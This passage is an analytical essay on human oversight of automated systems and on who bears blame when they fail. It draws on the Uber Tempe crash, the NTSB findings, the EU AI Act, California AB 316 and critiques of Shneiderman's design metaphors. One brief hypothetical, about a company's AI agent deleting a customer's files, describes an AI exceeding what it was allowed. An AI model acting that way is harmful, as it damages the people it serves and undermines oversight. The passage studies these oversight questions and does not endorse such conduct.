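Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

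Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve for no reason. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

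At about 40 miles per hour, the car traveled less than 4 meters between the alert and the impact, so an operator who waited for the alert could not have saved Herzberg. But the street was lit, nothing blocked Vasquez's view, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had looked down for nearly a third of the trip. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers later said that this phone was on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work phone.

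The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed video of the operators. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the problem behind Endsley's automation conundrum.

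### What happened to Uber and to Vasquez

Vasquez was blamed early. Elish recounts that within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against Vasquez. The NTSB's first report on the software came two months later.

Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighboring county, reviewed the case because local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter dated March 4, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why. She returned the case to local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it hadn't put a second employee in the car. Uber had settled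 with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available", as quoted in Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). This is close to Shneiderman's principle that people, not machines, are responsible. Mitchell applied it to the backup driver, but the principle applies equally to the people who designed the one-second delay.

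Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But she was the only person convicted, and she had no say over the software or the size of the crew. Uber's procedures already put a human in control and required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. That made it easy to hold Vasquez responsible, but it didn't make Uber's choices safer.

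### Records, investigations and lawsuits

Shneiderman can reply that he never wanted operators to take all the blame, since he also holds organizations responsible. He has long recommended audit trails. In 2007 he compared them to reviewing a game after it ends and cited aircraft flight recorders as a successful example. Operators can use such records to study a single failure, and developers can compare hundreds of sessions to find problems before anyone gets hurt.

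Without the car's records, nobody outside Uber would have known about the changing classifications or the delayed braking in the Tempe crash, and the public might have seen only a video of a woman looking down. The records also provided evidence against Vasquez, because the car filmed her face. What a company chooses to record therefore affects whom people can blame. Recording the driver in detail but keeping no data on the car's own decisions would be enough to create a moral crumple zone.

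Records can also mislead. Polk thought the video of the collision probably didn't show events accurately, and asked for an expert to work out what the driver could have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found the road better lit than the video suggested. Records also can't prevent anything unless someone looks at them. If Uber's supervisors had regularly watched the videos, the company could have noticed months earlier that operators were using their phones.

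Incident investigators can look beyond the nearest person more easily than courts can. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages, so it is free to examine everything that contributed to a crash. Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to stay on, put a second operator in each car, and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time. These changes probably did more to protect other pedestrians than Vasquez's conviction did, but an investigation that doesn't assign blame can't make a company pay damages.

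Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls a car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The driver had reached for a phone he had dropped. The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to him and 33 percent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. Dividing responsibility suits such cars better than holding one person responsible, because the driver and the software share control.

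### What the law requires of overseers and companies

The European Union's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, such as programs that assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its results, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to reject or reverse a result and to stop the system.

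Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

Neither article applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The date for systems built into regulated products is now August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle-safety laws, so these two articles wouldn't directly cover a case like Tempe.

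The Act fits Shneiderman's view that people must be able to control a system, and it addresses part of Elish's objection. It places these duties on organizations, which can face fines, and doesn't make the overseer personally liable for the system's mistakes. But neither article sets a minimum time for a decision. A bank could train its loan officers, give them the power to overrule the program, and still expect a decision every 30 seconds. A regulator might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but the text doesn't settle the question.

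The AI Act is mostly meant to prevent harm, while other laws determine who pays for it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. People injured by an AI system will have to show that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or its link to the harm in some cases, for example if the technical evidence is too complex.

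California has turned part of Shneiderman's argument into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, people or companies sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This matters for AI agents, which can take many steps that nobody specifically requested. Defendants can still argue that someone else was partly at fault. If a company's agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the company can try to blame the employee who clicked "approve".

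### What a designer has to provide

A company that tells its loan officers they are in control, and wants to hold them responsible on those grounds, has to provide four things:

- **Information.** The officer needs to see the applicant's income and debts, the main reasons for the score, and how often the program is wrong about similar people.
- **Time.** The officer needs enough of it to read the file, which rules out a quota of 120 decisions an hour.
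- **Authority.** The officer must be able to reject a score without asking permission or getting a worse performance review.
- **A working means of intervention.** Pressing "reject" must stop the decision before the bank sends a letter or moves any money.

If an operator lacks authority, working controls, time or accurate information, the other three can be useless. The pilots of Flight 447 had full authority, working controls and about four minutes, but the stall warning misled them. The Ethiopian 737 MAX crew knew about the override for MCAS, but couldn't use it effectively at that speed. Surgeons using the da Vinci robot have all four, so its maker can reasonably say that the surgeons perform the surgery.

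Vasquez also had all four, as long as she watched the road. But she had to watch it alone, in a car that usually drove well without her. Designers therefore have to provide these things in a form that ordinary people can use at the end of a long shift, and they should expect some people to stop paying attention. Even then, designers remain responsible for their own part, including a program that gets thousands of scores wrong, even if an officer has the power to correct them.

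The bank can test whether its officers really have control by slipping applications with deliberately wrong scores into their normal work. If most officers correct nearly all of these scores, the bank has some grounds for blaming an officer who approves everything unread. If most officers miss half of them, the bank should change the program or the job before it blames any officer.

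## Where the contrasts blur

If a bank's loan officers have the information, time and authority to overrule the program that scores applicants, the program is like both an intelligent agent and a supertool, even though Shneiderman contrasts the two. It is like an intelligent agent because predicting who will repay a loan seems to take intelligence. It is like a supertool because the officers use it to make their own decisions.

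Two descriptions are opposites only if nothing can fit both at once. Most of Shneiderman's fail this test. Xu reproduces the short descriptions from his book, and in each pair the two sides tend to describe different things:

- An intelligent agent appears to think and be knowledgeable, which is about its abilities. A supertool augments people's abilities and empowers them, which is about who steers and who benefits. A chess program that helps a grandmaster prepare for a match does both.
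- A teammate acts as a partner and uses natural language. A tele-bot boosts people's senses and movements and lets them work at a distance. A firefighter could fly a drone that says aloud where it detects heat.
- Assured autonomy means that a machine sets goals, makes independent decisions and improves its behavior. A control center helps people understand the situation and act before something goes wrong. A company could test a warehouse cart until it was confident of its safety, and still have supervisors watch 50 of them on a screen.
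- A social robot resembles a living thing and responds to emotions. An active appliance is cheap, reliable, easy to use and widely used. A talking toy could be all of these.

The description of assured autonomy leaves out the evidence of safety. Without that evidence, the term covers any machine that makes its own decisions, including a dangerous one, so the control center looks like the only safe choice.

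The last description favors Shneiderman's side even more. "Reliable" and "widely used" are signs of success, and an unreliable dishwasher is still an appliance. If appliances are reliable and popular by definition, they are bound to compare favorably with social robots. The description also leaves out how people treat appliances, such as the attachment Sung and colleagues found among Roomba owners.

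Human and machine control are opposed at the level of single decisions. When the 737 MAX pilots pulled the nose up and the MCAS software pushed it down, only one of them could prevail. But an aircraft involves thousands of such decisions, and its designers can give some to people and others to machines.

### Four contrasts or one

The HFES reviewer sees the same preference behind all four pairs, for machines that complement human abilities over machines that mimic them. But the pairs are separate contrasts, because a system can be on the human-like side of one and not another. A driverless car makes nearly all the decisions on a trip but has almost no personality, while PARO, the robotic seal, has a lot of personality but decides almost nothing that matters.

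These examples suggest that the contrasts involve at least two questions: whether a machine's makers present it as a living being, and who makes the decisions. The pair of social robots and active appliances is mostly about the first, and the pair of assured autonomy and control centers is mostly about the second. The other two pairs mix the questions, which may be why people argue so much about the word "teammate". One person objects to presenting a machine as a colleague, while another defends letting a machine take the initiative.

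The four equipment metaphors also suit different products and situations. Xu places supertools and control centers together in the corner of Shneiderman's grid where control and automation are both high. Xu assigns active appliances to standardized tasks and tele-bots to high-stakes work that needs a person involved throughout. Designers have a reason to keep all four metaphors, because designing a dishwasher and designing a surgical robot require different advice, but the metaphors aren't four independent ways to classify a product.

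### A rover, a robotaxi fleet and a coding agent

The table classifies three systems under all four pairs. The robotaxi fleet includes the cars and the people who assist them remotely.

| Pair | Mars rover | Robotaxi fleet | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent / supertool | Both | Intelligent agent | Both |
| Teammate / tele-bot | Tele-bot | Both | Teammate |
| Assured autonomy / control center | Both | Both | Both |
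| Social robot / active appliance | Active appliance, loosely | Active appliance | Neither |

Half of the twelve entries fall on both sides, for different reasons.

The rover fits both metaphors in the first pair, agent and supertool, because it makes some decisions and the planners on Earth make others. Like an agent, it chooses its path around rocks and adjusts its own schedule. For the planners it is a supertool, because they choose where it goes and can change a single setting when it gets into difficulty.

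Whether a coding agent counts as an agent or a supertool, the first of Shneiderman's pairs, depends on how someone uses it. A programmer who hands over a whole task and accepts every change is using an agent. If she checks the plan and approves the changes file by file, she is using something much closer to a supertool. She might do both in one afternoon with the same software.

Robotaxis can fit either side of the second pair, teammates and tele-bots, depending on the company. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car sends a question to a remote worker and can reject the answer, much as a human teammate might. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely, which makes it a tele-bot while they do so.

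All three systems can combine both sides of the third pair, assured autonomy and control centers. The rover and the robotaxis both have safety software and people who supervise or assist them. A company can run a coding agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the company's system where mistakes do no lasting damage, while a programmer directs several agents from one screen. The coding agent has the weakest assurance, since tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for.

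The third pair therefore doesn't distinguish these systems. It works better as two questions to ask about any of them: what evidence is there that the machine is safe, and who is watching it? A machine with no evidence of safety and nobody watching it would be worrying, but neither metaphor in the pair describes it.

Some of the one-sided entries are also debatable. To a passenger, the robotaxi is an agent that takes a destination and does the rest, while to the company's staff it is one of many machines on a display. The rover is an appliance only loosely, in that it does a bounded job and has settings, and NASA has posted on social media as if the rover were speaking. The coding agent chats like a social robot but has no body, and it does too many kinds of work to be much like an appliance.

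A metaphor often describes a system's relationship with one person, and the same system can relate differently to someone else. A designer who decides to build a supertool still has to specify who it will be a supertool for.

### How researchers classified ten children's designs

Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines*, used the four pairs to classify inventions by ten children aged 8 to 13. A teachable machine is a program that people train with their own examples, such as pictures of two toys that it learns to tell apart. All the children had trained one in an earlier session. They then invented their own with adult partners and drew them on large sheets of paper printed with questions about how to train the machine, what mistakes it might make and how it would recover.

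| Pair | Human-like side | Both | Equipment side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent / supertool | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Teammate / tele-bot | 1 | 0 | 9, by implication |
| Assured autonomy / control center | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Social robot / active appliance | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The two mixed cases came from Brian, 8, and Alan, 11 (both pseudonyms). Brian invented glasses that solve any math problem and never make a mistake. Alan's wall-mounted "Mr. Crab" recognizes emotions. The paper first describes both boys' designs as mixed but later classifies only Brian's that way.

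Adrian, 11, was the only child whose design fell on the human-like side of all four pairs. His robot guard, "Handy Helper", reads minds and slaps bullies. Adrian wanted it to have a mind of its own but worried that it might turn against him. He also said it would come when called, like a dog. In a separate analysis of values, Dwivedi and colleagues found obedience in six of the designs, including Adrian's. The four pairs cannot show that the most human-like machine in the study was also obedient.

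Nancy, 8, invented a portable machine that cooks whatever she orders. The researchers counted it as a supertool in the first pair but as assured autonomy in the third, because she expected it to cook without supervision. This is a little more evidence that the pairs don't all make the same contrast, unless the researchers applied different standards to each pair.

The equipment labels seem to have been applied generously. Ed's robot, which finds clothes on the floor and folds them, counted as having the features of a tele-bot because it can sense and grasp things, although nobody operates it. "Holo", a home-security hologram by 13-year-old Kevin, counted as a supertool and a control center. It opens the kitchen windows when he tells it to, and also by itself when it detects smoke. Under stricter definitions, more designs would probably have counted as mixed.

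Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the children mostly favored the designs Shneiderman recommends. They call their study exploratory, subjective and not conclusive, and there are several reasons to agree:

- With ten children, each child is worth ten percentage points. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.
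- They weren't a random sample. They belonged to a design team at the University of Maryland and had practiced training machines.
- The printed questions asked how they would train and correct their machines, which steered them toward human control. A fairer test would include children who got a blank sheet.
- One researcher classified the designs and refined the results in discussion with a second. The paper doesn't report how often two people working separately would have agreed.
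- The researchers work at Shneiderman's own university, and one of them, Hernisa Kacorri, had written a 2021 paper with him that called for human involvement in AI systems.

The study also ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The children mostly gave one-way commands to the machines they invented, but children who have grown up with chatbots might invent more talkative ones.

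The study by Dwivedi and colleagues appears to be the only published one that has classified designs with the four pairs. In a related study, *Delineating the Hybridity of Robotic Artifacts*, Rozendaal and Levillain showed 103 people videos of robots in different settings. They treat a robot's hybrid character as a way for designers to get away from robot stereotypes. Anyone who repeats the work of Dwivedi and colleagues should probably also treat hybridity as useful and make "both" and "neither" ordinary answers, because the interesting designs repeatedly fall into those categories.

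### Four types of control

Shneiderman has a better way of describing mixed systems, although he didn't present it as a repair to the pairs. In an April 2022 essay for the National Academy of Engineering, Shneiderman suggested four types of control:

- **Degree of control** restates the idea behind his grid. Cruise control, for example, automates a task but helps drivers manage their speed.
- **Shared control** divides a job by task, as a photographer and a digital camera do.
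- **Time frames of control** divide a job by how quickly someone has to decide. Machines often make the immediate decisions and people the slower ones.
- **Evolution of control** is change over the years as devices improve. Early automatic transmissions performed badly, and it took decades of refinement before they generally shifted gears better than people did. Drivers can still take over on steep hills or icy roads.

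Calling a thermostat an active appliance gives a designer very little information about who controls the heating, because control depends on the time frame. The thermostat turns the furnace on and off from minute to minute. The owner sets temperatures for different hours and days, changes them for visitors or vacations, and switches from heating to cooling when the season changes. Most owners want to make these slower decisions and are glad to leave the fast ones to the thermostat.

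An airliner is more complicated, and Shneiderman describes its control over at least four time frames. Automatic systems control the engines every millisecond, and pilots control the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers change its speed, altitude or flight plan from hour to hour. Managers also make maintenance decisions from week to week, using recorded engine data from that plane and others of the same design. It makes little sense to classify the whole airliner as an intelligent agent or a supertool, but it is easy to identify who controls its altitude over the next hour.

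The same approach clears up most of the entries marked "both" in the table of three systems. A robotaxi brakes by itself within a fraction of a second. A remote worker may answer its request for guidance about a blocked street, the passenger chooses the destination, and the company decides which parts of the city its cars can enter. An investigator who knows who or what makes each decision can ask a precise question after a crash.

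Shneiderman also divides driving by task. He writes that parking can be highly automated and that people should select the speed. In his view, encounters with emergency vehicles require full human control, because the driver may have to follow hand signals from the police. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel now encounter fire engines. His idea of evolution allows for such changes, but he doesn't say how good a machine has to be before people hand over a task. He says only that computers should do what they can do reliably, safely and in a trustworthy way, and that people should be able to override them.

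Sometimes a designer has a good reason to limit people instead. Shneiderman asks whether cars should be unable to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. He thinks this would save many lives, but it would also keep a parent from driving faster to get an injured child to the hospital. The pairs don't help answer this question, since a car with such a limit is neither human-like nor fully under its driver's control. Thinking in degrees at least suggests middle options, such as a loud warning, or a limit that drivers can override once but have to explain afterward why they did.

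The four types have limits too. They leave out presentation, so they don't help a designer decide whether to give a thermostat a name and a cheerful voice. Control over a long time frame is a poor substitute for control over a short one. A monthly review of a car's software can prevent a crash next month, but it can't stop one that is two seconds away. A product can also have human control in every time frame while the person most affected, such as a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, has none.

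### What Shneiderman concedes

Shneiderman doesn't defend a strict division. In the excerpt from his chapter on teammates and tele-bots, he asks whether people could have both a tele-bot's control and the helpfulness that "teammate" suggests, and he intends his combined designs to provide both. He also writes that users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates, and that a computer can be seen as one when it supplies information from huge databases and sensors. One of his examples is the Bloomberg Terminal, which he calls a supertool a few sentences later.

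Shneiderman also softens the contrasts in his other writing. In his 2021 essay, he grants that both his view of AI design and Maes's have value. He sides with empiricists, who learn from observing people, and says they question simple dichotomies because these can hide important nuances. This is surprising because he proposed four dichotomies himself, and the same essay contrasts Aristotle with Leonardo da Vinci. In the abstract of his September 2020 commentary, he describes his ideas as "a reframe", a chance to restart discussions about design, and expects other people to challenge and refine them.

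If the pairs are meant to start discussions, these concessions don't weaken them much. A team that has assumed its product will be a chatty assistant may benefit from spending an hour on how the same product would work as a tool. The exercise works because the starting points are far apart, even though the finished product will have features of both.

But the concessions weaken the pairs as an explanation of why products succeed or fail. If a successful product with a teammate's features can count as a combined design, and a failed one as a teammate, the theory can never be proved wrong. Someone who wants to test it has to classify the products before looking at their sales or accident records. They would also need a rule for mixed cases, which Shneiderman hasn't provided.

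The concession about users has a different problem, which is that Shneiderman's argument about responsibility depends on users remembering that they are in charge. If Wiles and colleagues' finding that some managers caught fewer errors holds up, users' words can matter even when the design stays the same, and Shneiderman has been too relaxed about them.

Shneiderman is firm about weapons. He wrote in the 2021 essay that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even when there is a strong case for autonomy in defense. The rule concerns who makes the decision, so it would apply whether or not the weapon looked human.

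Others have softened the contrast further. Xu describes current AI systems as having a dual role of "tool + collaborator" and accepts social robots and teammates as long as people keep the final authority. The title of a 2025 set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, makes the choice a matter of degree. That is easier to defend than a strict either/or choice, but a single scale from tool to teammate would repeat the mistake Shneiderman found in the old scale from human control to automation, because a machine can become more talkative without becoming more independent.

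### The sidekick as an alternative

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, find the argument "quite sterile" for people who have to build something. They propose the sidekick as a different metaphor, modeled on Batman's Robin and Han Solo's Chewbacca. A sidekick does some of the work and helps the hero do the rest, without getting in the way. Bruni and Riddle have a commercial interest in the idea because they work at Aptima, a company that designs systems for the American military and owns "Sidekick" as a trademark.

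They started with three rules for a good butler: learn your employer's preferences, anticipate their needs and remain discreet. These proved too general to settle design choices. The team then looked back over more than a dozen of its research projects and voted on six principles:

1. Automate any work that doesn't need the user's brain.
2. Fit the help to the user's way of working, and let the user turn it off.
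3. Earn trust by being open, reliable and aware of the system's limits.
4. Collect feedback, both from what users do and from what they say.
5. Choose simplicity over clever features.
6. Show each user the data that suit them and their task, instead of giving everyone everything.

One result is CHEWBACCA, a prototype for Navy aircraft mechanics that runs on augmented-reality glasses, which display information over the wearer's view. The Navy is short of experienced mechanics, so junior ones have to do difficult repairs. The table compares CHEWBACCA with a supertool for the same job, such as a searchable manual on a tablet.

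| Question | Built as a supertool | Built as a sidekick |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and starts an action? | The mechanic looks up the procedure. | The glasses detect what the mechanic is doing and bring up the next step. |
| What does the user see? | The whole manual, with search and zoom | The current step with some tips, and a list of tools |
| How can the user intervene or undo? | By going back or opening another page | By turning the help off, or by telling the system what she is doing |
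| Who answers for failure? | The mechanic and the Navy | The six principles don't say. |
| What is measured as success? | How quickly and accurately she finishes the repair | How close a junior mechanic comes to an expert's work |

Designers can get more specific advice from the sidekick metaphor than from "supertool" about when a system should help and how much it should show. This advice comes more from the six principles than from Robin or Chewbacca, and a designer could follow all six without the metaphor. The principles also overlap with Shneiderman's recommendations, including openness and an off switch. The sidekick is perhaps best understood as a combined design with a memorable name, although Bruni and colleagues say that it lies outside the range from tool to teammate.

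The sidekick differs most from Shneiderman's approach in trying to anticipate what users need. His users look over the options and choose, while a sidekick guesses what they need and removes the rest. ALFRED, another Aptima prototype, searches hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts and learns from what they read and mark. This could save an analyst days of searching. But if she has spent a month reading about one border, ALFRED may give a low rank to the report she most needs to see, which is about another border. Bruni and colleagues recognize that such systems can cause complacency and errors of omission, but a sidekick's discretion makes an omission harder to notice.

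The metaphor also leaves out responsibility, which is central to Shneiderman's argument. If CHEWBACCA misidentifies a valve and shows the wrong step, a junior mechanic may not know enough to object. A tablet with the whole manual would be slower to use, but she would have to identify the valve herself.

Bruni and colleagues describe three prototypes and report no measurements of how well people worked with any of them. They have applied the idea only to one person working with one system in demanding fields such as defense, and they leave a comparison with other design frameworks for later. That comparison could involve giving some mechanics the glasses and others the tablet, planting a few wrong instructions in both, and counting how many each group follows.
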